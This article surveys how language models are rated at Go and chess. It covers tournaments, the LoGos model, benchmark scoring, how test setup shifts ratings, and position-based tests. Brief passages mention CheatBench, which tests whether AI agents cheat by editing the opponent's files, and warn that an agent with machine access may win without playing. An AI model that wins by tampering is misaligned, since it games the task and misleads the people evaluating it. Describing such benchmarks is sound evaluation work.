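|---|---|---|
| o4-mini – GPT-4o | 4–0 | o4-mini by 19 |
| GPT-4o – DeepSeek-R1 | 3–2 | DeepSeek-R1 by 32.6 |
| o4-mini – Grok 4 Fast | 3–2 | Grok 4 Fast by 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 – o4-mini | 3–2 | DeepSeek-R1 by 39.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast – DeepSeek-R1 | 4–1 | DeepSeek-R1 by 46.3 |

In three of the five pairings, the model that won more games was behind on the board on average. In one game, Grok 4 Fast had the better position against o4-mini but lost because it made too many illegal moves. Zommers found that o4-mini was the most reliable at avoiding illegal moves, which helps explain how it beat Grok 4 Fast. A rating calculated from wins alone would have measured how reliably a model avoids illegal moves at least as much as its skill at Go.

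The results table shows games against the engines for only one of the four models, GPT-4o. It lost all ten games against Wally, by an estimated average of 61 points, and all ten against KataGo, by an estimated average of 178. The ten losses to Wally put GPT-4o at least 180 rating points below it on the Elo curve used in chess, with 95% confidence. Zommers attributed GPT-4o's play to not understanding ko, liberties and atari (when a group has one liberty left).

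These games cannot establish Zommers's conclusion that even the strongest model was below 500 Elo, in the bottom 5% of players, though it may be true. GPT-4o never beat an engine, and the other three models had no results against one, so they could be linked to the anchors only through GPT-4o. The tournament shows that the software works and that forfeits can dominate the results, but four or five games per pairing are too few to show much about the order of the models.

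### Training a model on Go without having it play

Wang and colleagues had earlier tried to teach Go to LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. They trained it to predict the board after a move, estimate the territory, score and chance of winning, and explain positions in words. The evaluations came from KataGo and the explanations from Go books. The researchers found that this method would be too expensive for teaching the model to play, so they tested the model only on proxy tasks.

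The best version predicted the next board correctly in 99.44% of cases, and a prediction counted as correct only if every point on the board was right. Before training, the model scored zero. A version that learned all the tasks together scored 96.08%. It estimated the score to within 1.74 points on average and the chance of winning to within 4.49 percentage points. The model counted territory badly, so the researchers gave it a counting function to help it estimate the score.

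If errors were independent, a model that updated its own board with 99.44% accuracy per move would have the right position after 240 moves in only about 26% of games. At 96.08%, it would do so in fewer than one game in 10,000. A tester can avoid this problem by supplying the current board each turn, but the proxy tasks still do not show whether the model would choose good moves. The same team ran full matches and reported win rates for Doudizhu, a Chinese card game, but has no comparable result for Go.

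### LoGos: a language model trained to play Go

Ma and colleagues went further and trained a language model to play full games. Their model, LoGos, builds on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models and comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. It receives the moves so far, writes an analysis, and ends with a move and an estimate of the chance of winning.

The researchers began with more than 5 million games by professionals and top amateurs, and had KataGo analyse 10 million positions from them. For each position, KataGo listed its ten most promising moves, the likely continuations and the chance of winning after each move. A program wrote this up in a fixed format, giving the side to move, an analysis of several candidates and the best move. The team added 100,000 human comments on positions, mixed in worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, and trained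 the model to reproduce all these texts.

After this stage, the model could analyse a position in fluent prose but often chose a poor move. Ma and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the more successful ones more likely. LoGos wrote 16 answers for each position, and a formula scored them:

| KataGo's ranking of the chosen move | Starting reward | Deductions |
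|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | Up to 0.1 for misjudging the chance of winning |
| 2nd or 3rd | 0.8 | The same, plus up to 0.2 for a worse move than the best |
| 4th to 10th | 0.6 | The same as for 2nd or 3rd |
| Outside the top ten | 0.4 | Always 0.3, leaving 0.1 |
| Answer in the wrong format | 0 | None |

Suppose LoGos picks KataGo's second choice, whose chance of winning is five percentage points lower than the best move's, and misjudges that chance by ten points. The deductions are 0.067 and 0.05, so the reward is about 0.68. These graded rewards worked better than rewarding only KataGo's first choice, probably because a model new to Go seldom finds the best move and would otherwise learn little from most attempts.

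Both training stages were necessary. When the researchers skipped the first and applied reinforcement learning to ordinary Qwen and DeepSeek models, none reached the level of an 18-kyu network on the team's test. When they kept the first stage but trained the model to give only the move, without analyzing alternatives, it stayed below 50%, while the full method reached 88%.

### KataGo-Bench-1K and its scores

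That test, KataGo-Bench-1K, contains 1,000 positions from games by players of various strengths. A model's answer counts as correct if its move "falls within the annotated candidate moves", which are the ten moves KataGo rates most promising. A correct answer therefore need not be KataGo's top-ranked move. With about 250 legal moves in a position, a random move would count as correct roughly 4% of the time.

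Ma and colleagues compared LoGos with several general-purpose models and with KataGo's human-imitating network, which they set to four different ranks. These are some of the scores:

| Player | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Network at 18 kyu | 67.4% |
| Network at 1 dan | 79.7% |
| Network at 5 dan | 85.5% |
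| Network at 9 dan | 87.8% |
| LoGos (7B) | 88.1% |
| LoGos (32B) | 88.6% |

The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 18-kyu network is far too large to be due to chance. It supports the conclusion that these general-purpose models chose much worse moves than the weakest rank the network imitates. At that rate, about 79 of every 120 moves Claude played would not be on KataGo's list.

The top scores separate the players less clearly. LoGos scored 0.8 percentage points higher than the 9-dan network, or eight positions in 1,000, but each score has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The network's score rises only 8.1 points from 1 dan to 9 dan, so a two-point error corresponds to about two ranks.

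LoGos also had an advantage on this test. Its training rewarded moves that KataGo ranks highly, which is what the test measures, whereas the 9-dan network learned to play like people. Strong players sometimes choose moves outside KataGo's list, and a good imitation of them should do the same. LoGos could therefore equal the network's score and still lose to it in a game. The test also penalizes all moves outside the list equally, whether they lose two points or a whole group.

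Scores from other Go tests are not comparable with these. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* counted a move as correct only if it was KataGo's first choice after 400 visits, and amateurs ranked about 6 dan and above scored 39.5%. Claude's 34.3% was scored under a looser rule that accepted up to ten moves per position. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) counted whatever move the human had played as correct, even if it was bad. Its system, which joined a language model to KataGo, matched the moves of 5-dan players 50% of the time, the same as the human-imitating network.

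### LoGos in full games

The researchers also had LoGos play matches against DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and networks that imitate players ranked from 1 kyu to 9 dan. It also played Golaxy-GiantElephant, an engine they place at the level of a mid-ranking professional. They chart LoGos's win rates without error margins and describe it as comparable to human professionals.

A separate tournament between models of different levels checked whether KataGo-Bench-1K reflects strength in real games. Elo ratings from the tournament, updated after each game with $K$ at 32, had a correlation of 0.92 with the test scores. This makes it reasonable to use the test to tell weak players from strong ones. It gives little support for close comparisons, because a pool that includes both very weak and very strong players can produce a high correlation even if the test ranks the strongest players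 wrongly. The ratings come from a closed pool, so they do not place LoGos on a human scale.

A model with a high test score can still lose a full game, as one of LoGos's games against Golaxy-GiantElephant shows. LoGos had a large advantage for the first 160 moves, then made several mistakes in the next 40 and lost. One mistake was to answer Black's move at H8 nearby when the most valuable point was H16, on the other side of the board. Ma and colleagues think a top amateur would find this kind of decision fairly easy.

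The mistakes fit a wider pattern in which accuracy fell as the list of moves grew longer. KataGo does not have this problem because it receives the current board. The researchers therefore added a 19 by 19 grid to the prompt, with 1 for a black stone, −1 for a white stone and 0 for an empty point, and trained the model again. The new version remained accurate in positions after more than 200 moves, which is strong evidence that much of the trouble came from reconstructing the board. It should also hold a lead better in full games, but the position test alone cannot confirm that.

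LoGos plausibly chooses moves at professional strength in most positions, but the evidence for its strength over a whole game is weaker. A long match against ranked human players, or against opponents calibrated with them, would be more convincing than an advantage of eight positions over a network.

### What Go training did to other abilities

Training a model intensively on one subject can damage its other abilities. LoGos instead improved on nearly all the general tests that the researchers used. These are some of the results for the 32-billion-parameter version:

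| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LoGos (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 46.0 | 63.6 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 20.0 | 56.7 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 95.2 | 96.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.9 | 50.9 |

The smaller version of LoGos scored 37.9 on GPQA Diamond, below the corresponding Qwen model's 39.9, although Ma and colleagues write that LoGos did better on every general test.

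The gains can't be credited to Go, because LoGos also trained on a large amount of reasoning in mathematics and coding, and the Qwen model in the table did not. In a better comparison, the researchers kept the reasoning data the same and varied the amount of Go. With 10 million Go examples, the MATH score went from 97.0 to 97.4, AIME from 73.2 to 72.9 and GPQA Diamond from 61.9 to 60.6. The Go data seems to have done little harm and brought no clear benefit.

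Wang and colleagues had more mixed results when they trained LLaMA-2-7B on Go. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 53.6% to 60.0%, but its score on questions about geometric shapes fell from 19.2% to 7.6%. They suspected the model had forgotten skills that the Go training did not exercise. The reasoning data that Ma and colleagues mixed in may have prevented the same problem in LoGos.

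### How strong are the models of 2026?

Nobody appears to have published results from full games of Go between 2026 frontier models and rated engines. Google's Game Arena has not done so either, since the games Kelly announced in February were poker and Werewolf. *TsuGO* (2026) tests language models on Go puzzles rather than full games.

*CheatBench* (2026) comes closer. It starts AI agents in twenty full-board positions that favour them, with a limit of eight moves per game, and they win only if KataGo resigns. But the benchmark tests whether agents cheat, and it deliberately allows them to edit the opponent's files. Even an honest win would show only that the agent could finish off a winning position, which an agent that cannot play an opening might be able to do.

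The general-purpose models that Ma and colleagues tested were released between September 2024 and February 2025, so their scores should not be treated as those of current models. Progress in chess has been too uneven to use for adjusting the scores, since some newer models play worse than older ones. Today's best models may play Go far better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but how much better is unknown.

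### A protocol for rating a model at Go

A tester who wanted to fill this gap could build a ladder from programs that already exist:

| Anchor | Approximate strength | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | Below 30 kyu | Checking that a model can finish a game |
| Wally | 30 kyu | Rating complete beginners |
| KataGo's human-imitating network at 18, 10 and 5 kyu, then 1, 5 and 9 dan | The rank it imitates | Rating most models |
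| GNU Go | 5 to 10 kyu | Checking the network's results against a different kind of program |
| KataGo with fixed visits | Strong amateur to superhuman | Rating the strongest models, with handicap stones |

The largest gap is between Wally and the 18-kyu network. Handicap stones can bridge it, since the network could give a 27-kyu player nine stones. Before testing any model, the tester should have neighbouring anchors play each other to check the distances between them. The network's ranks come from the Go server KGS, so the tester should state that a result of "5 kyu" is a KGS rank.

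Every game needs the same written conditions. Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5 would suit most tests, provided that the controlling program plays out any dispute about dead stones. The model should play half its games with each colour. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* describes its engine well, giving the network file, the number of visits, the rules and the komi. *CheatBench* also specifies the KataGo version. A time limit, such as the 20 seconds per move that KataGo had against Shin, is less useful because its effect depends on the computer.

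If the human-imitating network always plays the most likely human move, it may repeat the same openings. Choosing moves at random in proportion to their probability makes the games more varied and keeps more of the human blunders. The two versions may differ in strength, so the tester should calibrate the one that the models will face.

Once a short search has found evenly matched anchors, the number of further games needed depends on how much one rank affects the result. If the stronger player scores 63%, as in the current European formula, about 55 even games will place a model to within one rank either way; at 71%, about 19 are enough. Sixty games after the search would be a sensible minimum.

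Illegal moves can decide a match, as they did in Zommers's tournament, so the tester should publish the number of forfeits and KataGo's estimate of the score at the time of each one, alongside the ordinary results. Readers could then tell whether a low rating came from bad play or from a failure to give a legal move. The full game records are also worth publishing, because readers could check them to see whether a model had exploited one of KataGo's known blind spots.

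Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. According to chessbenchllm, a game of chess costs at least $0.94 with GPT-6 Astra at its medium setting. A Go game has about three times as many moves, so sixty games would cost about $170 at the same rate per move.

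## How the test setup changes the rating

The tester must choose how to show the board, whether to list the legal moves, and how many illegal moves to allow. In chess, some of these choices have changed the same model's rating by hundreds of points.

### The LLM CHESS ablations

Kolasani and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that keep the model fixed and change one part of the test. By default, *LLM CHESS* doesn't show the model earlier moves, and the model must request the legal moves and the board, which is drawn with chess symbols. They varied these conditions for two models at their low reasoning settings, with 30 games per condition against the player that moves at random. The table gives each model's share of the points.

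| Setup | o4-mini (low) | Grok 3 Mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Board always in the prompt | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 93.3% | 68.3% |
| Both in the prompt, so making a move is the only action | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| Board drawn with letters | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Board as a FEN line | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| FEN board, no legal-move list | 86.7% | 36.7% |
| Earlier moves listed | 76.7% | 75.0% |
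| Earlier moves listed, making a move the only action | 95.0% | 66.7% |

Thirty games are enough to detect only large differences. If every game ended in a win or a loss, two scores near 50% would have to differ by about 25 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. More than half of each model's default games were draws, which makes the scores vary less, so the threshold here is closer to 13 points. o4-mini's gains of 20 points or more are well above it. Grok's 10-point gain when its only available action was making a move is below it, and its 13-point gain from seeing the earlier moves is borderline. With sixteen comparisons in the table, one could pass the threshold by luck.

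On the Elo curve, o4-mini's rise from 73.3% to 95.0% with a FEN board equals about 335 points. All the ablations used the random player as the opponent, so the gain against a real engine could be larger or smaller. In 74 default games, o4-mini never forfeited, but it drew 55% of them, mostly by reaching the move limit or by stalemate, which leaves the opponent with no legal move. The more readable board must therefore have helped mainly by turning draws into checkmates.

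### Board format, move history and the legal-move list

The drawing with letters contains the same information as the drawing with chess symbols, yet o4-mini scored 15 points more with the letters. FEN adds the castling and en passant rights, but these matter in few positions. o4-mini more likely gained because it had seen far more FEN lines and letter diagrams in training than boards made of symbols. The true effect of the format may be larger, because the software answered every illegal move with a FEN line, whichever format the model used. Grok's score barely changed between formats, so a tester who picks a single format may favour one model over another. Showing both a FEN line and a drawing, as chessbenchllm does, reduces that risk.

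Listing the earlier moves improved the quality of play more than the results. Blunders fell from 11.2% to 1.6% of o4-mini's moves and from 9.1% to 3.5% of Grok's, but o4-mini's score rose by only 3.4 points. A random player seldom exploits a blunder, but an engine often does, so the move history may help much more in rated games than it did in the ablation. Kolasani and colleagues left it out of the default prompt because a chess engine can choose a move from the board alone, and because longer prompts made some models worse at following instructions in early trials.

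Removing the legal-move list lowered Grok's score from 63.3% to 36.7%. With a FEN board, o4-mini's score fell from 95.0% to 86.7% without the list, a drop that could be chance. The paper's appendix makes this comparison, but its main text compares the 86.7% with o4-mini's default score of 73.3% and describes an improvement. That is misleading because the default games did not use a FEN board.

Giving the model a list of legal moves changes what the test measures, because the model then only has to choose a move and doesn't have to work out which moves the rules allow. Kolasani and colleagues included the list partly because, without it, so many models would fail that their scores would bunch together at the bottom.

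Requiring the model to ask for information also tests how well it uses tools, and o4-mini gained 23 points when it no longer had to ask. An agent with access to the machine that runs the game may win by means other than playing, so the tester must isolate the engine from the agent.

### Retries, forfeits and timeouts

Testers differ in how many chances they give a model to produce a legal move:

| Test | Legal-move list | Attempts | Feedback after an illegal move |
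|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM CHESS* | On request | 3 | The move was illegal, with the position in FEN |
| chessbenchllm | No | 2 | The move was illegal |
| *Game Arena* | No | 4 | The move was invalid |

The number of attempts allowed per move can greatly affect the rating. If 98% of a model's attempts are legal and its errors are independent, then over 40 moves it would forfeit about 55% of its games with no retry, under 2% with one retry, and almost none with three.

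Real errors are not independent, since a model that has misread a position may misread it again. On 5 March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 played the random player twice on chessbenchllm. It won one game by checkmate in 19 moves and forfeited the other after two illegal moves. Illegal moves also become more common late in the game, according to *Game Arena*, so a model that reaches an endgame has more chances to forfeit.

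Timeouts are harder to interpret, because a slow reply may be caused by the company's servers. Kolasani and colleagues allowed ten minutes per reply, and giving OpenAI's reasoning models longer did not solve the problem. They suspected that certain positions triggered a failure in the models. They excluded timeouts from the results against the random player but counted them as losses against Dragon, on the grounds that a real player has to move in time. That rule is reasonable for a chess match, but it means that a model's rating can fall because it thinks for longer.

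### Reasoning effort

More reasoning usually improves a model's score but increases its output. In the default setup, o4-mini scored 70.9% against the random player at low effort, 84.3% at medium and 96.1% at high, while its output grew from 680 tokens per move to 2,156 and then 5,695. Changing only the board format to FEN raised the low-effort score to 95.0%, about the same improvement as switching from low to high effort.

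The ratings on chessbenchllm show how much the effect varies between models:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 649 | 1866 | 1755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 623 | 1963 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 2037 | 2178 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 457 | 307 | 735 | 1585 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |

Gemini 3 Pro's rating rose by 1,340 points between medium and high effort, far more than the error margins. The share of its first attempts that were legal also rose, from 95.2% to 99.7%. Over a 40-move game, that reduces illegal first attempts from about two per game to about one every eight games. GPT-5.5 did not improve with extra effort.

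Gemini 3 Pro therefore has no single chess rating, and a table that omits the reasoning setting leaves out a factor that can affect the rating more than the choice of model. Setting names are not comparable across companies, because each company decides how much reasoning "medium" means. A company may also change that amount with its next release.

### The wording of the prompt

Saplin found that longer prompts did not get models to finish a game, but Dynomight later raised GPT-4o's level considerably by changing the prompt.

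In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) replaced this trial and error with an automatic search. They used half of a set of 1,118 Lichess puzzles to search for better prompts and the other half to test them. Every search began with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Some of the six search methods used another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to generate new instructions, in some cases using descriptions of the tested model's mistakes. Others added examples of puzzles that the tested model had already solved.

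Across eight models, the searches raised puzzle scores in some cases, left them unchanged in others, and lowered them in the rest, depending on the model and the method. A prompt that suits one model may therefore put another at a disadvantage. Puzzle scores do not show how many rating points a better prompt is worth.

The models gave illegal answers even though the starting prompt listed every legal move. The rate was 9.0% for Muse Spark 1.2, 4.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and 0.5% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Lesort and colleagues note that bad formatting can cause such answers, so clearer formatting instructions might help some models without improving their chess.

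A tester can either give all models the same prompt or tune the prompt for each. A shared prompt is simpler and shows what a user would get without special effort. Tuned prompts come closer to measuring each model's best play, but they are fair only if the tester spends the same effort on every model.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 and 2201

The largest disagreement over a recent model concerns Gemini 3.1 Pro. *ChessBench* (2026), a report that Anthropic's Claude wrote from the public tables of a website of the same name, ranks it first among language models with a rating of 1149. Bhaskar and colleagues rated it 2201 in their QUEEN study. The gap is 1,052 points. The ChessBench website is separate from chessbenchllm, which has rated the model too:

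| | *ChessBench* | Bhaskar and colleagues | chessbenchllm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1149 | 2201 | 2178 and 2037 |
| Reasoning setting | Not given | High | High and medium |
| Scale | The site's own Elo | Lichess | Lichess Classical |
| Opponents | Not given | Eight engines rated 1978 to 2865 | Two Maia networks, the engine Eubos, a random player and other models |
| Games | Not given | 32 | 18 and 60 |
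| Model's reply | Not given | Written analysis with a move | A single move |

These sources leave too many gaps in the *ChessBench* column to fully explain the disagreement, but comparing several models rules out a difference in scale as the explanation. The next table uses each model's highest chessbenchllm rating at any reasoning setting.

| Model | *ChessBench* | chessbenchllm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
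| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | 2178 | +1,029 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1015 | 2018 | +1,003 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1100 | 1889 | +789 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | 1148 | +119 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | 523 | −596 |

The Gemini models gain 789 points or more and GPT-5.5 loses almost 600, so again no single constant converts one scale to the other. Something in the opponents or the setup must have affected the models differently.

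Illegal moves are one possible explanation. *ChessBench* gives each model a coherence score, the share of its moves that were legal multiplied by the share of its games with no illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coherence is 0.810, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. On chessbenchllm, 99.5% of the model's first attempts at medium effort were legal, and at that rate about 18% of 40-move games would include at least one illegal attempt. The model was probably about as reliable on both sites, but chessbenchllm allows a retry, which would have saved most of those games.

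Even if all of those games were forfeits, the effect on the rating depends on the opponents. Against equal opponents, a 19% forfeit rate would lower Gemini's rating by only about 67 points. Against much weaker ones, it would cap the rating, because a model that forfeits 19% of its games can score at most 81%, which corresponds to a rating 252 points above its opponents'. If ChessBench's opponents were rated around 900, even a far stronger player with the same forfeit rate could not get much above 1149. Weak opponents and strict forfeits could therefore together explain most of the gap, but this is conjecture until the opponents' ratings are known.

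GPT-5.5's results are firmer evidence that the setup matters. Its coherence of 0.890 on ChessBench means that at least 89% of its games there had no illegal move. At its legal-move rates on chessbenchllm, 96.8% to 98.0%, only 27% to 45% of games would have no illegal move if it made 40 moves in each. ChessBench may have given it a list of legal moves, or may count only the final attempt at each move. Either would make GPT-5.5 look more reliable, and a list would also help it win.

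A lower reasoning setting could also have reduced Gemini's rating. Gemini 3 Pro's drop of 1,340 points is big enough to account for the whole gap, although Gemini 3.1 Pro itself lost only 141 points between high and medium reasoning. The fixed openings that Bhaskar and colleagues used are a less likely cause. In *Game Arena*, a second tournament that started each game from one of 20 popular openings produced a similar overall ranking.

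The higher rating has better support. Two tests with known opponents but different engines, prompts and rules both put Gemini 3.1 Pro near 2200 on a Lichess scale at high effort. *ChessBench* interprets 1149 as novice or casual strength but says its scale may not match FIDE's. Plomecka and colleagues rated the same model at 1315, but in a closed pool, so the closeness to 1149 isn't evidence for the lower rating. A few dozen games against Bhaskar and colleagues' engines under *ChessBench*'s rules would show whether the rules or the opponents caused the gap.

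### Should forfeits count?

*ChessBench* makes the strongest case for counting illegal moves against a model. It argues that a model that moves a bishop through a pawn has lost track of the board, since anyone who has learned the rules can avoid this mistake, and that its low rating is therefore fair. As evidence, it reports that giving a Claude Opus model a list of legal moves raised its legal-move rate from 8% to 73%.

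The improvement suggests that working out the legal moves was a major obstacle, but even when given the list, the model failed 27% of the time at a task that only required copying a move. The starting figure is also suspiciously low, since every version of Claude Opus on chessbenchllm made legal first attempts at least 85% of the time without a list. The format or the prompt probably caused many of the failures.

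There is also a practical argument for counting forfeits. FIDE's rules end a game at a player's second illegal move, and someone who uses a model to play chess needs it to finish the game. Kolasani and colleagues made instruction-following part of their test to measure how models work as agents.

*A Harness for LLM Chess*, a post on Lichess, argues the opposite, that models play badly mostly because people prompt them badly. Its writer built a system that gives models memory and enforces legal moves. The errors in *LLM CHESS* support part of this argument. About 38% were illegal moves, and the other 62% were replies from which the software could not extract a valid action. A model can lose through such replies even if it has tracked every piece correctly.

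Forfeits can make a model score well below its chess ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.3% against the random player and forfeited 18 of its 31 games. Kolasani and colleagues then had R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini each suggest a reply, and had GPT-4.1 combine the suggestions. The score rose to 62.9%, with no forfeits. A group of only GPT-4.1-mini copies won no games, so most of the extra points probably came from R1's own chess ability.

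Leaving out the forfeited games would have changed the result again, because R1 scored 77% in the 13 games it finished. That sample is small and may be biased towards games that R1 won before it could make an error that forfeited the game. Excluding forfeits can therefore overstate a model's strength, although counting them can understate it.

The better solution is to publish two ratings, each from a separate set of games against the same engines. The first set would use strict rules and count every forfeit as a loss. The second would supply a FEN board and a list of legal moves, and allow enough retries that almost every game reaches a normal end. The difference between the ratings would show how many points the model loses through unreliability. *Game Arena* already reports retries separately, and chessbenchllm publishes a legal-move rate beside each rating, but neither figure shows how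 well the model would have played without the errors.

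## What single positions show that full games do not

A game produces one result from dozens of decisions. An engine can judge each decision by comparing its evaluations of the position before and after the move. A tester can grade the moves of a finished game this way, or give every model the same fixed positions and ask for one answer in each. Both methods help explain why a model wins or loses.

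### From centipawns to winning chances

A move's centipawn loss is Stockfish's score for the position before the move minus its score afterwards, both from the moving player's side. The loss is zero for the best move and never negative, because the earlier score is already based on the best continuation.

Raw centipawns can mislead, since losing 300 of them matters much more in an even position than in a won one. Lichess therefore converts a score of $c$ centipawns into a win percentage, using a formula based on games between players rated about 2300:

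$$W = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1\right)$$

Suppose a player in an even position makes a move that leaves them 300 centipawns behind. $W$ is 50% before the move. After it, the exponent is 0.00368208 × 300, or about 1.105, and $e^{1.105}$ is about 3.02, so $W$ is 50 + 50(2/4.02 − 1), or 24.9%, a drop of 25.1 percentage points. A player who goes from 900 centipawns ahead to 600 ahead also loses 300, but $W$ falls only from 96.5% to 90.1%.

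Kolasani and colleagues call a loss of at least 30 percentage points a blunder, 20 a mistake and 10 an inaccuracy, so the first example is a mistake. They attribute these cutoffs to Lichess, but older Lichess code, quoted in the forum thread *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, applies cutoffs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a scale from −1 to +1. A change of 0.3 on that scale is only 15 percentage points. The table uses the formula above to show how many centipawns a player in an even position would have to lose under each set of cutoffs.

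| Class | Kolasani and colleagues | Centipawns lost | Older Lichess code | Centipawns lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder | 30 points | 376 | 15 points | 168 |
| Mistake | 20 points | 230 | 10 points | 110 |
| Inaccuracy | 10 points | 110 | 5 points | 54 |

Blunder rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same cutoffs. The conversion from centipawns to expected score also depends on who is playing. According to *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, Stockfish's documentation equates a one-pawn lead with a 50% chance of winning and almost a 50% chance of a draw. That is an expected score of nearly 75%, while the Lichess formula gives 59%. Most language models are rated below 2300 and probably win from such a lead even less often.

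A model can blunder rarely and still seldom choose the engine's top move. Against the random player, o4-mini at its medium setting blundered on only 4.2% of its moves, but Kolasani and colleagues found that it chose Stockfish's top move just 19.5% of the time. Many positions have several good moves. A random opponent also soon falls far behind, and Lichess warns that lopsided positions make play look more accurate because most moves barely change the outcome. The same model would probably blunder more often in close games.

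*Strength Estimation in the Game of Go* (Neubauer, 2024) defines two similar measures, the win rate a move loses and the points it loses, both according to KataGo. Once a game is decided, mistakes barely change the win rate. A player who is 60 points ahead and throws away 20 is still almost certain to win, but the points measure records the error. However, the points measure can also penalise a safe move that gives up a few points to secure the win.

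### Five levels of chess questions

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, wrote 3,500 questions at five levels, roughly in the order in which people learn the game:

| Level | Questions | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List all legal moves, or give the position after up to 15 moves |
| Motifs | 600 | Find every pin or fork |
| Short tactics | 900 | Find the first move of a puzzle |
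| Position judgement | 500 | Choose Stockfish's score from five options |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose which of four comments fits the position |

The test covered 15 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for 23 runs in all. Only four runs scored above 50%. GPT-5 with reasoning came first with 79.3%, but its scores ranged from 97% on structural questions to 40% on position judgement, where guessing would score 20%. The models as a group did worst on short tactics, averaging 17.4%.

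GPT-5's 40% on position judgement shows that it could not reliably predict Stockfish's score, but it may have been better at telling who was winning. The options were −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 centipawns, and a model that answered 200 when the correct answer was 400 got no more credit than one that answered −400. A good player might also know who stands better without knowing what number Stockfish would give. GPT-5 used an average of 14,823 tokens on these questions, more than on the puzzles, so short answers do not explain its low score.

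Reasoning raised scores by 14.7 percentage points on average, and GPT-5's by 35. Wen and colleagues read GPT-5's wrong answers and found four common failures. It misread the board, for example by misplacing a knight or inventing a piece. It misjudged which moves were legal. Sometimes it analysed a position correctly but then gave a different, worse move, and sometimes it said that no answer existed when one did.

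To check how much misreading the board mattered, the researchers added a written list of the pieces to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. One of the 50 tasks is to produce such a list, but it accounts for less than 3% of the questions, so most of the improvement must have come from other tasks. Misreading and miscalculation are harder to tell apart in a lost game, because either can lead a player to give away a knight.

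### How models search for a move in Go

In a life-and-death problem, or tsumego, the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. The main test in *TsuGO* has 200 easy problems (15 to 11 kyu), 200 medium (3 kyu and stronger) and 200 hard (5 to 6 dan). The model either chooses the first move from four options or finds it without any.

The benchmark also scores how the model searched. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the model's visible reasoning and turns it into a tree of the moves it considered. Two human experts checked 300 of these trees and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the feature. The search score is

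$$100\left[0.5(1 - w) + 0.3f + 0.2(1 - r)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the share of the tree spent on wrong first moves, and $f$ is 1 if the model examined the correct move first and 0 otherwise. The last term, $r$, is the number of candidates it examined before the correct one, divided by the total number of candidates. If the model never examined the correct move, $r$ is 1.

Suppose a model considers three moves, examines the correct one second, and spends half its effort on it. Then $w$ is 0.5, $f$ is 0, $r$ is 1/3, and the score is 38. Examining the correct move first would raise the score to 75.

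On the medium and hard problems with four options, the language models scored between 30.1 and 37.3. A player who took the options in random order and gave each the same effort would average 32.5, so most of the models did about as well as that. KataGo scored 73.9 on the medium problems and 57.0 on the hard ones.

The next table adds results for problems without options. The unguided search is a Monte Carlo tree search with no neural network to suggest moves. It and KataGo were each limited to 200 simulations or visits.

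| Player | Correct: easy, four options | Correct: easy, no options | Correct: hard, no options | Search score: easy, no options | Search score: hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 19.0% | 46.6 | 15.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0% | 27.8% | 4.4% | 26.4 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3% | 17.0% | 5.3% | 19.1 | 7.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 31.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Unguided search | 33.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 13.1 | 13.4 |
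| KataGo | 97.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 53.3 | 41.5 |

*TsuGO* concludes that most models search more like the unguided program than like KataGo. Results on the hard problems support this, since only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher search score than the unguided program. The models still found the correct move more often than that program, so they evidently have some useful knowledge of Go shapes.

The search score depends on knowing the answer as well as on searching well. A model that guesses the correct move and considers nothing else scores 100, while one that first rules out a tempting mistake loses points. The 0.91 correlation between search scores and accuracy therefore comes partly from the formula itself. For Gemini, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out dead ends and make its search look more direct than it was.

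KataGo's 49% on easy problems is also misleading. With the whole board available, it may prefer a large move elsewhere to saving a small group, which can be sensible in a real game but fails the puzzle. Its score rises to 97% when it has to choose from the four options. LoGos, the language model trained on Go, also tended to play elsewhere or continue the game as a whole, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

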